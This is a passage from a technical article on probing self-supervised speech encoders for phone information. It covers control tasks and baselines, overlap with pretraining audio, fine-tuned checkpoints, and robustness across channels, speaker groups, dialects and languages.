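| Words | Yes, for words in both sets | Readable word identity and a probe that can exploit it |
| Clusters of MFCC frames | Yes | Readable acoustic detail and a probe that can exploit it |

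For a linear phone probe with hundreds of thousands of training frames, the untrained baseline is usually more informative than the control tasks. Control tasks with word or cluster labels become more useful when the probe has a hidden layer or when labelled speech is scarce.

### Can the vectors contain the control labels?

Objections to control tasks also matter for speech. Pimentel and colleagues argue that combining structure with randomness makes the task trivial and unlike natural language. The control task labels "love" as always a noun or always a verb, so the best possible model simply memorises each word's label. They prefer to keep the real labels, change the vectors, and measure how much information is lost, for example by replacing each contextual word vector with one that ignores context. Spectral and untrained baselines for speech also keep the real labels and change the vectors.

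Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. They ran the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, a text model, before and after randomly resetting its weights. If control accuracy depended on the probe alone, the reset would not have changed it. The table gives linear probe results from their study and from Hewitt and Liang, who had also tested an untrained network. The two studies use different corpora and tag sets, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

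| Vectors | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| GPT-2, trained | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| GPT-2, random weights | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points when Li and colleagues reset GPT-2 to an untrained state and kept the same probe. The control task requires only recognising each word, and the trained model's vectors made that easier. With ELMo, control accuracy was highest on the untrained network. That network still received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so word identity was easy to read from it.

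Hewitt and Liang can answer that they never treated control accuracy as a property of the probe alone. They argue that a probe's results depend on the vectors it is given as well as on the probe itself, and they used selectivity to compare vectors too. Probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.3 points more accurate on real tags than probes on the untrained network, but 10.8 points more selective, which suggested to them that probes on the second layer rely less on memorised words.

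Selectivity is a sound way to compare two probes on the same vectors, since the vectors then affect both control scores. It is riskier for comparing encoders. If each word were given a random label, HuBERT's layers 9 and 10 would probably get high control scores because a probe can easily identify words from those layers, and their selectivity would drop. Yet a linear probe for phones scores 86% and 87% on those two layers, within a point of the best result for any HuBERT layer.

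## When the probe is trained or tested on pretraining audio

An untrained baseline shows how much pretraining helped on the test recordings, but part of that help may be limited to recordings used in pretraining. Researchers often test on such recordings because LibriSpeech supplies both the pretraining audio and the phone labels. According to PyTorch's *HUBERT_BASE* page, HuBERT Base was pretrained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech's training audio. Those hours include the 100-hour clean subset that researchers usually use to train phone probes.

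Probing on pretraining audio goes back to the 2018 CPC experiment, which used the same 100-hour set for pretraining and probing. In *TERA*, Liu, Li and Lee kept CPC's phone labels and its division of the 100 hours into training and test parts. Both parts are pretraining audio for any encoder pretrained on the full 960 hours. *Contrastive prediction strategies for unsupervised segmentation and categorization of phonemes and words* (2021) pretrained its encoders on the 100-hour subset and Buckeye, then trained its phone probes on the 100-hour subset again. In *Audio ALBERT* (2020), Chi, Chung and colleagues pretrained on the 360-hour clean subset and chose the 100-hour one for probing because it was new to the encoder.

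### Four combinations of seen and unseen audio

In this section, audio is "seen" if the encoder's pretraining set contained it and "unseen" otherwise. The probe's training and test audio can each be seen or unseen, which gives four cases. Most readers of a probe score want to know what the score would be on new recordings, so the biases below are relative to that score.

| | Tested on seen audio | Tested on unseen audio |
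|---|---|---|
| **Probe trained on seen audio** | Estimates how readable phones are in the pretraining set. Too high if the encoder separates phones better in seen audio. | Estimates how a probe fitted to seen audio works on new recordings. Too low if the vectors of new audio are distributed differently. |
| **Probe trained on unseen audio** | Rarely of interest. Better test vectors would raise the score, and a different distribution would lower it. | Estimates how readable phones are in new recordings. No bias from overlap. |

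Training or testing a probe on pretraining audio does not leak phone labels, because a self-supervised encoder never receives a transcript. Only the encoder's vectors may differ between seen and unseen audio, in quality or in distribution.

The quality of an encoder's vectors could differ between pretraining audio and new speech because the encoder has processed its pretraining audio many times. Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT's second stage for 400,000 updates, each on about 275 seconds of audio (4.4 million samples). That totals about 30,600 hours, so the encoder processed each of LibriSpeech's 960 hours about 32 times. If HuBERT partly memorised which of its cluster numbers occur in which recording, its vectors might separate phones more cleanly in those recordings than in new speech.

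A probe trained on pretraining audio can score lower on unseen audio, even when the phones are just as separable there, because the vectors are distributed differently. Suppose that in pretraining audio the vectors of two equally common phones are normally distributed along one direction, with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe trained on them puts its boundary at 0 and misclassifies 2.3% of frames. If all vectors from unseen audio are shifted by 0.25, the same probe misclassifies 3.7% of frames, while one trained on unseen audio would move its boundary and still misclassify 2.3%.

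For an encoder pretrained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, SUPERB's phone recognition task trains the probe on pretraining audio and tests it on other audio (upper right cell). Tanibata and colleagues pretrained on LibriSpeech and probed on TIMIT, and Yang and Tang pretrained on 360 hours of LibriSpeech and probed on the Wall Street Journal recordings, so neither study used pretraining audio for the probe (lower right cell). Their test speech also differs from the pretraining speech in microphones, speakers and reading material, so a lower score would not show how much overlap with the pretraining audio had helped.

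Overlap matters most when the encoders being compared differ in whether their pretraining data included the probe's training or test audio. If one encoder was pretrained on LibriSpeech and another on podcasts, a probe on LibriSpeech's 100-hour subset uses audio that was in only the first encoder's pretraining data, which may explain part of the difference in their scores.

### Do encoders treat seen audio differently?

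The evidence most often relevant here comes from privacy research. Tseng, Kao and Lee (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models*, tried to tell from an encoder's vectors alone whether an utterance had been in its pretraining set. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen seen utterance scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The unseen utterances come from LibriSpeech's development and test sets in the first row below, and from VCTK, another corpus of English speech, in the second. For the third row, Tseng and colleagues played the LibriSpeech recordings backwards.

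| Test | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | TERA | CPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen audio from LibriSpeech | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Unseen audio from VCTK | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| LibriSpeech, reversed | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The first row may reflect differences in recordings and speakers rather than in how encoders represent audio they have seen. The seen utterances all came from the 100-hour clean subset, while the unseen ones came from four other subsets, two of which contain the more difficult "other" recordings. The speakers also differ between the two groups. When Tseng and colleagues tried to detect whether a speaker, rather than an utterance, had been in the pretraining set, the AUC was at least 0.9995 for all four encoders.

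They took the VCTK result as a sign that their choice of unseen data had not caused the effect. But VCTK is a poor control for this, because a different corpus should be even easier to tell apart from LibriSpeech's training audio than LibriSpeech's own test sets are.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how easily LibriSpeech's training and test sets can be told apart without an encoder. A simple classifier given only summary measures of each recording, such as MFCCs, pitch and loudness, separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.998. File size, duration and word counts were enough for an AUC of 1.00. An AUC of 0.94 on LibriSpeech could therefore arise without any memory of the pretraining audio.

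Dong and colleagues also tested two models that take in sound and answer in text. On LibriSpeech, their detection method reached an AUC of 0.94 for one model and 0.71 for the other. On SPGISpeech and Clotho, two corpora whose training and test sets the simple classifier could not tell apart, the method scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance. These results make the 2022 figures weak evidence of memorisation, but they don't prove that HuBERT would also score at chance on matched data, because the method used the models' text output, not the vectors of an encoder.

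The results on reversed recordings support the same conclusion for HuBERT. Reversal keeps the voice, microphone and background noise but produces speech that HuBERT never processed in pretraining. The AUC barely changed (0.936 to 0.932), so the signal probably comes from properties that survive reversal. TERA's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.62, so some of its signal depended on the direction of the speech. That part could come from memory of particular utterances or from some other difference between the subsets that reversal hides.

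### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared phone-probe accuracy on audio used in pretraining and on unseen audio with everything else held equal. Bhati, Villalba and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Regularizing Contrastive Predictive Coding for Speech Applications*. They pretrained one CPC encoder on LibriSpeech's 100-hour subset and another on its 360-hour subset, then trained linear phone probes for both on the 100-hour subset. Only the first encoder had been pretrained on the probe's audio, but the second had been pretrained on 3.6 times as much speech, so any difference between their scores mixes the two effects.

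Tseng and colleagues pretrained one TERA model on the 100-hour subset and another on the same recordings reversed, and report that the two performed about equally well on phoneme classification. This is an indirect hint that pretraining on the exact recordings matters little. Still, the reversed audio contains the same voices and nearly the same short-time spectra, so the second model had trained on much of the same information.

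Testing one encoder on LibriSpeech's training and test sets would not settle the question either, given how much those sets differ. A better design starts by dividing the training speakers into two halves, A and B, with similar hours, recording quality and numbers of men and women. A researcher then pretrains encoder *E*_A on half A and encoder *E*_B on half B, with the same architecture and number of updates. For each encoder and each half, a probe trains on some of that half's speakers and is scored on the others. Writing acc(*E*, *D*) for the accuracy on half *D*, the effect of overlap is

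½ × {[acc(*E*_A, A) − acc(*E*_B, A)] + [acc(*E*_B, B) − acc(*E*_A, B)]}.

Each bracket compares the two encoders on the same recordings, so it doesn't matter if one half is easier. If one encoder is better overall, its advantage raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose *E*_A scores 85.0% on A and 84.0% on B, and *E*_B scores 84.4% on A and 84.8% on B. The effect is ½ × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7 points. Comparing seen with unseen audio within a single encoder would give 1.0 points for *E*_A and 0.4 for *E*_B.

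This design covers the table's diagonal, where the probe trains and tests on the same kind of audio. Testing each probe on the half it wasn't trained on would fill in the other two cells. Holding back some chapters by the speakers in each half would show whether any advantage comes from the recordings or from the speakers' voices.

The experiment would take a moderate amount of computing, since Tanibata and colleagues pretrained their encoders on two graphics processors. But it would need several random starting points per half, because an effect of even 0.5 points would be worth knowing about.

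Until someone tests this, a reasonable guess is that overlap between the pretraining and probe audio changes phone accuracy only slightly for an encoder pretrained on hundreds of hours, and that the bias could be larger for one pretrained on a small set. Researchers can avoid the question by training and testing the probe on audio that was not used for pretraining.

### Speakers and chapters in both halves of the probe's data

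Even if neither set overlaps with the pretraining audio, the probe's training and test sets may share voices, recording sessions or even sentences with each other. LibriSpeech makes this easy to avoid because its standard subsets have no speakers in common. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) notes that the 251 speakers of the 100-hour subset, the 40 of the clean development set and the 40 of the clean test set do not overlap. The problem arises when researchers randomly split a single subset.

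For phone probes, sharing speakers between the training and test sets seems to do little harm. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* probes six encoders on the development set, which none of them had processed in pretraining. It compares probe results when the training and test speakers are the same and when they are different, and reports that the results "don't differ much". Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) relied partly on that finding when they let speakers appear in both the training and test sets in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*.

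The geometry of the vectors may explain this. Suppose a frame's vector is roughly a phone part *p* plus a speaker part *s*. The probe's score for class *k* is then *w*ₖ·*p* + *w*ₖ·*s* + *b*ₖ. The 2023 study and its follow-up both found that speakers differ along directions nearly at right angles to those along which phones differ. If *w*ₖ lies along the phone directions, *w*ₖ·*s* is close to zero for any speaker, including one the probe never trained on.

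Untrained networks lack this property. In an untrained CPC, the main speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned, so a new voice can shift the probe's phone scores. Sharing speakers between the training and test sets may therefore raise the untrained baseline's accuracy more than the trained encoder's, which would make pretraining look less useful than it is.

Random splits usually share more than speakers between training and test data. Gubian and colleagues drew individual phone segments at random, so segments of the same sentence can end up in both sets. Comparing splits with shared and separate speakers doesn't show how this affects a score. Results from Ioannides and colleagues suggest it could matter. Besides phone probes, they trained linear probes to identify which book chapter an utterance came from, using the average of its vectors. One person reads each chapter, but most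 people read several, so the probe has to use information about the recording session or reading style as well as the voice. It was right 88.2% of the time on HuBERT, 59.5% on WavLM and 93.2% on S-JEPA.

Utterances from one chapter also share names and vocabulary, which a contextual encoder's vectors can reflect. Researchers in speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, already control for chapters. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Based Feature for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) includes a list of test pairs in which two recordings of the same speaker always come from different chapters. Splitting a phone probe's data by speaker also keeps the training and test sets from sharing chapters, because each LibriSpeech chapter has only one reader.

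### Checkpoints that have already learned from transcripts

Probing the wrong version of an encoder is a more serious error. Developers publish checkpoints (saved sets of weights) both straight after pretraining and after fine-tuning the whole network on transcribed speech. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to produce letters, which are closely related to phones, so the probe score no longer shows what the encoder learned without labels. The mistake is easy to miss because a fine-tuned checkpoint loads normally and its vectors have the usual size and frame rate.

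Names ending in "960h" usually indicate fine-tuning. The model cards for Facebook's *Wav2Vec2-Base-960h*, *Wav2Vec2-Large-960h* and *Data2Vec-Audio-Base-960h* describe models pretrained and fine-tuned on 960 hours of LibriSpeech. PyTorch's *WAV2VEC2_ASR_BASE_960H* page adds that both steps used the same audio, so the training data for these encoders includes even the transcripts of the 100-hour subset. The number can also refer to the transcribed hours alone. PyTorch's *WAV2VEC2_ASR_LARGE_LV60K_960H* was pretrained on 60,000 hours without transcripts, then fine-tuned on 960 hours with them. The version to probe is Facebook's *Wav2Vec2-Base*, which was trained on audio alone.

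The rule doesn't apply to HuBERT. The checkpoint hubert-base-ls960 also has 960 in its name, but the card for Facebook's *Hubert-Base* describes it as pretrained on audio alone. In the Hugging Face collection of the models by Hsu and colleagues, the note beside this checkpoint reads "fine-tuned", but PyTorch lists it as not fine-tuned, and the collection's fine-tuned versions have names ending in "-ft". According to the card, the model also has no tokenizer, the component that turns a recogniser's output into text, which is a useful sign that it has not been fine-tuned.

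This mistake may appear in published results. The 2024 orthogonality study lists "base-960h" versions of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec among its self-supervised encoders. If these are Facebook's checkpoints, two of the six were trained on transcripts. Only those two had later layers with less readable speaker information than an untrained network. Training on transcripts could cause this, since recognising words doesn't require telling speakers apart. Gubian and colleagues probed the pretrained-only English checkpoint and reported speaker accuracy below an untrained network's only for the last two layers of their French model. The studies' methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

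### A protocol for avoiding overlap

LibriSpeech's clean development and test sets are convenient for probing an encoder pretrained on the corpus's 960 training hours. Each has 40 speakers and 5.4 hours of speech, or about 970,000 frames of 20 milliseconds, which is more than enough for a linear probe.

1. Read the model card and confirm that the checkpoint has not been fine-tuned. Record its exact name.
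2. List the encoder's pretraining corpora and choose probing audio outside them. An encoder pretrained on 60,000 hours of LibriVox needs extra care, because LibriSpeech's recordings come from LibriVox too. Unless the developers removed the test speakers and books, use a corpus from another source, such as TIMIT.
3. Train the probe on 32 of the development speakers and tune its settings on the other 8. Test once, on the 40 test speakers. Use the same split for the untrained and spectral baselines.
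4. If a comparison with older work requires the 100-hour subset, report that score next to one on unseen audio, and label both.
5. State the overlap in the paper, even when there is none. For example: "HuBERT Base (hubert-base-ls960), pretrained on LibriSpeech's 960 training hours, not fine-tuned. Probe trained on dev-clean and tested on test-clean. No recordings shared with pretraining, and no speakers shared between probe training and test."

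## Testing a probe on other recordings, speakers and languages

Even if a probe's data don't overlap with the encoder's pretraining audio, its accuracy may hold only for English audiobook recordings. Accuracy usually falls on telephone calls, children's speech or other material unlike the training data. The encoder, the probe's weights or the labels can cause the drop, and a few extra training runs will often distinguish these causes.

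### Three causes of a drop

One cause of lower accuracy on new speech is that the encoder's vectors contain less of the information that separates the phones, perhaps because noise covers part of the sound or because pretraining included no similar voices.

A probe can also lose accuracy on new recordings because its boundaries between classes are misplaced, as when the vectors shifted in the earlier example with pretraining audio. If a telephone line adds the same vector *c* to every frame's vector, the probe's score for each class *k* changes by *w*ₖ·*c*, and the probe chooses some classes too often. A probe with new weights would classify the phones as well as before.

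The new corpus may also have a different phone set or less accurate labels. For example, if a child says "wabbit" for "rabbit", an aligner that relies on dictionary pronunciations labels the first sound r, and a probe that predicts w is marked wrong.

Retraining the probe on the new speech separates lost information from misplaced boundaries. Let acc(S→T) be the accuracy on speech of type T of a probe trained on speech of type S. Then

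acc(S→S) − acc(S→T) = [acc(S→S) − acc(T→T)] + [acc(T→T) − acc(S→T)].

Retraining a probe on the new recordings recovers the part of the accuracy drop caused by misplaced decision boundaries. If a probe scores 85% on audiobooks and 60% on telephone calls, and a probe retrained on calls scores 78% on them, then 18 of the 25 points lost come from the boundaries. The other 7 come from lost information or from the labels.

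Both probes need the same phone set and similar amounts of training data. A probe retrained on only half an hour of labelled calls will score too low, which will make misplaced decision boundaries look like lost information. Cutting the audiobook training set to half an hour as well makes the comparison fair.

A retrained probe may still be less accurate on the new speech because that speech is harder for any method to classify. A telephone line, for example, removes the high frequencies that help distinguish s from f. Running the same comparison on MFCCs shows how much harder the new speech is for features that aren't learned.

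| Result | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| Retraining recovers the whole drop | The encoder's vectors move when the speech changes, but the phones are as readable as before. |
| Retraining recovers little, and the MFCC score holds steady | The encoder represents phones less well in the new speech. |
| Retraining recovers little, and the MFCC score falls as much | The new speech or its labels are harder. The drop shows little about this encoder in particular. |
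| The drop shrinks when people correct the labels | That part of the drop concerned neither the encoder nor the probe. |

Researchers can also standardise the new vectors with their own mean and standard deviation, which needs no labels, and then apply the old probe. If the score recovers, a simple shift or rescaling caused much of the drop. This check works best when both sets contain a similar share of silence, since that share affects the mean.

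### The same sentences through six channels

Ma and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a change of recording. They used six versions of TIMIT with the same sentences, speakers and hand-made phone labels, so only the sound differs.

| Version | How the recordings were made |
|---|---|
| TIMIT | Original studio recordings |
| FFMTIMIT | A second, free-field microphone at the same sessions |
| WTIMIT | Retransmission over a 3G mobile network in wideband quality |
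| STC-TIMIT | Retransmission through one telephone channel |
| NTIMIT | Retransmission over a telephone network, with a separate call for each sentence |
| CTIMIT | Retransmission over cellular handsets in a van driving around New England, with dropouts, crosstalk and noise |

The four encoders were vq-wav2vec, its predecessor wav2vec, Mockingjay and DeCoAR. Mockingjay is a Transformer that learns to reconstruct masked stretches of a spectrogram, and DeCoAR does something similar with a recurrent network that reads the recording in both directions. Ma and colleagues trained logistic regression on each encoder's last layer, using TIMIT's 61 labels, and mapped the predictions to 39 phones for scoring. They trained a probe on each of the six versions and tested it on all six, giving 36 combinations of training and test data.

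| Features | Macro-F1, same version (%) | Relative drop on other versions | Approximate macro-F1 on other versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 38.0 | About half | 19 |
| Mockingjay | 40.6 | 26.8% | 30 |
| vq-wav2vec | 65.0 | 12–14% | 56–57 |
| DeCoAR | 67.1 | 12–14% | 58–59 |

Filterbank features (the energies from which MFCCs are computed) also lost about half their score. The drop for wav2vec was between Mockingjay's and those of the two best encoders.

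These drops mostly measure misplaced decision boundaries. Every version is tested equally often in the matched and mismatched averages, so a version that is hard for every probe lowers both. The averages differ in whether the probe was trained on the version it is tested on. The encoders' smaller drops therefore mean that their representations of phones stay in roughly the same place when the channel changes. They don't show how much phone information the encoders lose on bad telephone lines.

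The worst case has both causes. With DeCoAR, a probe trained and tested on clean speech scored over 70%, but one trained on clean TIMIT and tested on the cellular recordings (CTIMIT) scored under 30%. A rough calculation suggests that boundaries account for part of this drop. If a probe trained on CTIMIT had also scored only 30% on it, the other five versions would need to average 74.5% to give the matched average of 67.1%, which is unlikely because two of them are narrowband telephone speech.

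Ma and colleagues also ranked the 36 combinations by the conditional entropy of their confusion matrices, which is 0 bits for a perfect probe and at most 5.29 bits with 39 phones. The lowest value, 1.60 bits, came from training on the free-field microphone and testing on the original recordings. By this measure, changing the microphone did not make the probe worse. Most errors in this combination were between similar sounds, such as s and z or the vowels of "bat" and "bet".

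The highest value, 3.18 bits, came from training on the free-field microphone and testing on cellular speech. The errors were spread widely, and the probe confused silence and the vowel "ah" with almost every other phone. Ma and colleagues could not explain why this happened to so many vowels and nasals. The unfamiliar vectors may have given weak evidence for every phone, so that the probe's bias terms, which favour common classes, determined its prediction.

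Ma and colleagues suspected that Mockingjay did badly because it was pretrained on 360 hours of clean speech, while the others had 960 hours that included noisier recordings. The results in *TERA* give some reason to doubt this, because Mockingjay's phone accuracy fell on both LibriSpeech and TIMIT when Liu, Li and Lee added the 500 noisier hours of LibriSpeech to its pretraining data. But they tested only on clean speech, so the extra hours might still have helped on cellular recordings.

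All four encoders are older than HuBERT and WavLM, and the drops may differ in size for those newer models. WavLM was trained to predict clean targets from noisy input, so its vectors may move less when the channel changes.

### From LibriSpeech to TIMIT

In a different kind of domain test, *TERA* (Liu, Li and Lee) pretrained the encoder on LibriSpeech, then trained one set of probes on LibriSpeech and another on TIMIT. Because each corpus had its own probes, the test doesn't show whether a probe's boundaries would be misplaced on a corpus it wasn't trained on. NPC in the table is another encoder that learns by predicting masked frames.

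| Features | Linear probe on LibriSpeech (%) | Linear probe on TIMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 47.9 | 54.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| NPC | 67.3 | 65.8 |
| Mockingjay | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| CPC | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| APC | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| TERA | 74.1 | 74.1 |

With a linear probe, TERA's score stayed the same when the domain changed to TIMIT, but the MFCC score rose by almost 7 points, which cut TERA's lead from 26 points to 19. With a hidden layer in the probe, the lead shrank from 19 points to 11. MFCCs can't adapt to a domain, so TIMIT's task is probably easier for a linear probe, perhaps because it has hand-made labels and 39 classes instead of 41. Liu, Li and Lee conclude that the change of domain doesn't affect TERA, but its score didn't rise on the easier task as the MFCC score did.

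This could mean that TERA represents phones less well in TIMIT's recordings. It could also be because TERA's pretraining audio included the LibriSpeech probe data, or because TIMIT has far fewer labelled frames. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that equal scores on two corpora are weak evidence of robustness unless a baseline without learning also scores equally on both.

Liu, Li and Lee also say that adding noise during TERA's pretraining improved results on unseen data. The gain on TIMIT with the linear probe was 0.2 points, which is too small to mean much with 24 test speakers.

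### Speaker groups: bias and noise

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, distinguish two problems an encoder can have with a group of speakers, embedding bias and variance. With bias, the encoder puts a phone in a different place for, say, children than for adults, so boundaries learned from adults are misplaced for children. With high variance, it puts the phone in the right place on average but scatters individual examples more widely, so they overlap with other phones and information that distinguishes them is lost.

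Herron and colleagues used clean recordings of 951 American English speakers from a dataset for testing voice assistants. They trained linear probes to classify the 25 most common phones, using one vector per phone, the average of the middle third of its frames. They trained some probes on a single group, such as children, and others on a balanced mixture of groups with the same total number of speakers. The children-only probe therefore had twice as many children to learn from as the balanced one. If the encoder were biased, the children-only probe should have classified children better.

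The test covered six encoders, including WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on transcripts. The table gives results after the encoders were fine-tuned for speech recognition. The gap is the percentage difference in macro-F1 between the best and worst groups, with balanced training.

| Comparison | Gap across the six encoders | Effect of training on one group |
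|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Under 1% | Helped the group in early layers, and less in later ones |
| Adults and children | 2.7–4.2% | Adults-only training helped adults; children-only training helped nobody, including children |
| Native, Latino and Asian dialect groups | 4.5–7.7% | Small gains for the matching group at many layers, mostly early ones |
| Caucasian and African-American speakers | 1.9–3.5% | Minimal gain for Caucasian speakers and none for African-American speakers |

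In the later layers, where the probes worked best, the same groups scored highest no matter which group the probes were trained on. Herron and colleagues conclude that there is some bias, especially in early layers and for particular phones, but that variance is the bigger problem. They repeated the tests on encoders that had not been fine-tuned and found similar patterns.

They also measured the scatter directly. For each speaker and phone, they took 30 examples and computed the squared distance from each to its three nearest neighbours of the same phone. They preferred this to distance from the phone's average because some phones, such as r, form two clusters, and the average falls between them. Children's phones were more scattered than adults', and African-American speakers' phones were more scattered than Caucasian speakers'. Phones with more scatter also had lower probe scores.

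There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Herron and colleagues normalised the vectors of each utterance before training any probe, which removes any constant shift between speakers. That shift is the simplest form of bias, so a probe on raw vectors might depend more on who is in its training set. The study also used automatic alignments, and Herron and colleagues point out that an aligner that makes more mistakes on children's speech would scatter children's vectors even if the encoder represented their speech perfectly.

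### Children, speech disorders and dialects

The alignment problem is serious enough for child speech that *Child-Adapted Structured Phonological Representations for Interpretable Speech Sound Analysis* (2026) tests its systems on hand-annotated speech. The stated reason is that labels from automatic alignment provide no common, independent ground truth for comparing systems trained in different ways. Children also have shorter vocal tracts than adults, vary more in their speech and are still acquiring the sound system, so all three causes can operate at once.

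*Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations* (Li, Hasegawa-Johnson and McElwain, 2024) compared phoneme recognition for adults, children aged 8 to 10 and children aged 1 to 4. For the youngest group, it attributes the advantage of fine-tuned encoders largely to learning features of older children's speech and adapting them. This fits the idea that features from adult speech are a poor match for small children, but it is evidence about fine-tuning, not frozen vectors.

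Muthu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*, trained probes on Mandarin recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes articulation imprecise. They tested the probes on other dysarthric speakers and on two synthetic versions of the same sentences, one imitating the speaker's voice and one in a neutral voice.

| Test speech | Phoneme error rate at the last layer | Best F1 for finding phone boundaries |
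|---|---|---|
| Dysarthric | 66% | 0.33 |
| Synthetic, imitating the speaker | 26% | 0.44 |
| Synthetic, neutral voice | 4% | 0.59 |

Misplaced boundaries would produce the opposite order, because the probes had trained on dysarthric speech. They worked far better on synthetic speech, which they had not trained on, so the main problem must be in the dysarthric vectors or their labels. The labels probably contribute, because Muthu and colleagues derive the correct phonemes from the transcript. If a speaker intends t and produces d, the reference is still t. For the boundary test, they warn that their aligner is less reliable on dysarthric speech.

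The encoder here was Whisper's, which was trained on speech with transcripts. The phoneme probe was a small convolutional network trained with CTC loss, so its error rates aren't comparable with frame accuracies.

*Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) finds a similar effect in frozen HuBERT. Projecting phone vectors onto a single "nasality" direction clearly separates nasal from oral consonants in healthy speakers, but in dysarthric speakers the two groups overlap, and the overlap increases with clinical severity. Here too, forced-aligner errors could add to the overlap.

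The labelling problem is clearest with dialects. *Probing in the Wild* (Shang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used speech from eight regional varieties of Mandarin to probe a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on Mandarin. The researchers had no phonetic labels, so they generated them with a universal phone recogniser, then used a lookup table to convert each phone into features such as "nasal" or "labial". At layer 7, macro-F1 for "nasal" was 0.78 on Beijing speech and averaged 0.58 on the other seven varieties. The corresponding scores for "labial" were 0.65 and 0.64.

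Shang and colleagues suggest that the encoder has tied the finer distinctions closely to the speech in its pretraining data. Another possible explanation is that the recogniser labels other speech less accurately than Beijing speech. They argue that this should lower the scores for all features fairly evenly, but a recogniser can easily make more errors on some features than others. They also list as a limitation that its error rate may differ between the varieties.

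The largest gap in their results, 0.83 against 0.54, is for the feature that marks click consonants, which Mandarin doesn't have. They exclude this feature from their analysis, but whatever caused the gap could have affected the other features too. Rare classes are one possible cause. If a probe has an F1 score of 0.83 on both common values of a feature, and the test set also contains a rare third value that the probe never predicts, macro-F1 falls to (0.83 + 0.83 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.55. Until someone labels a sample by hand, the Beijing advantage is weak evidence about the encoder.

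### Other languages

Researchers can't simply test an English phone probe on Vietnamese, because the two languages have different sets of phones. They usually train a new probe for each test language and vary the encoder's pretraining language instead. This measures how well a linear probe can identify phones from the encoder's representations, but it doesn't test whether decision boundaries learned on one language would work on another.

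Gubian and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, and an untrained model. They tested each on all four languages and on Thai, for which they had no pretrained model. The number of phones (38 to 51) and the forced aligner varied by language, so scores aren't comparable across test languages. Models can be compared within a test language, because they were all tested on the same audio and labels.

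In the first few layers, the pretraining language made little difference. From about layers 4 to 6, accuracy kept rising for the model pretrained on the test language but levelled off or fell for the others. The advantage was usually modest, even though the languages have quite different sounds. It was largest for Vietnamese, but that model's pretraining data were also unusual, with 13,000 hours that included YouTube, compared with 960 hours of audiobooks for English. Speaker probes showed no such advantage.

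de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, found the same pattern with a tighter comparison. Their wav2vec 2.0 model had 831 hours of Dutch. They compared it with one pretrained on 960 hours of English and another on 100,000 hours in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch. Linear probes for 37 Dutch phones did best on the Dutch model. The models scored alike at the output of the convolutional layers, and the difference emerged in the Transformer.

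The advantage was much less clear in an ABX test, which involves no training and checks whether two examples of one phone are closer to each other than to an example of another phone. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that the language-specific information occupies only a few directions of the vector space. A linear probe can put its weight on those directions, while the ABX test uses distances between whole vectors, which also depend on all the other directions.

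They also tested spontaneous speech, which is rare in this literature. The Dutch model's lead was generally larger on face-to-face conversations than on audiobooks. Its pretraining data included conversations, while the English model was pretrained only on audiobooks and the multilingual model on parliamentary speeches. Speaking style therefore probably explains some of the difference. The test covered only three speakers for each kind of speech.

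Earlier work shows that a raw comparison between languages can be misleading. Ji, Patel and Scharenborg (2022), in *Predicting within and across language phoneme recognition performance*, tested English-pretrained encoders on TIMIT and on Mboshi, a Bantu language. They trained linear classifiers to predict articulatory features of each frame, such as voicing and place of articulation, and separately trained phoneme recognisers on the same frozen vectors.

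| Features | Articulatory F1, English | Articulatory F1, Mboshi | Phoneme error rate, English (%) | Phoneme error rate, Mboshi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 0.637 | 0.656 | 24.9 | 56.3 |
| CPC | 0.719 | 0.692 | 22.3 | 45.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.769 | 0.762 | 13.4 | 32.6 |
| HuBERT | 0.856 | 0.831 | 10.2 | 23.0 |

The phoneme error rates of HuBERT and MFCCs both rose by a factor of about 2.3 on Mboshi, so the increase reflects a harder task rather than poor transfer. The Mboshi task had 68 phonemes instead of 39 and recordings from only three speakers. HuBERT's error rate was 59% lower than that of MFCCs in both languages. The frame probes do show a small loss in transfer, since HuBERT's lead over MFCCs fell from 0.22 to 0.18.

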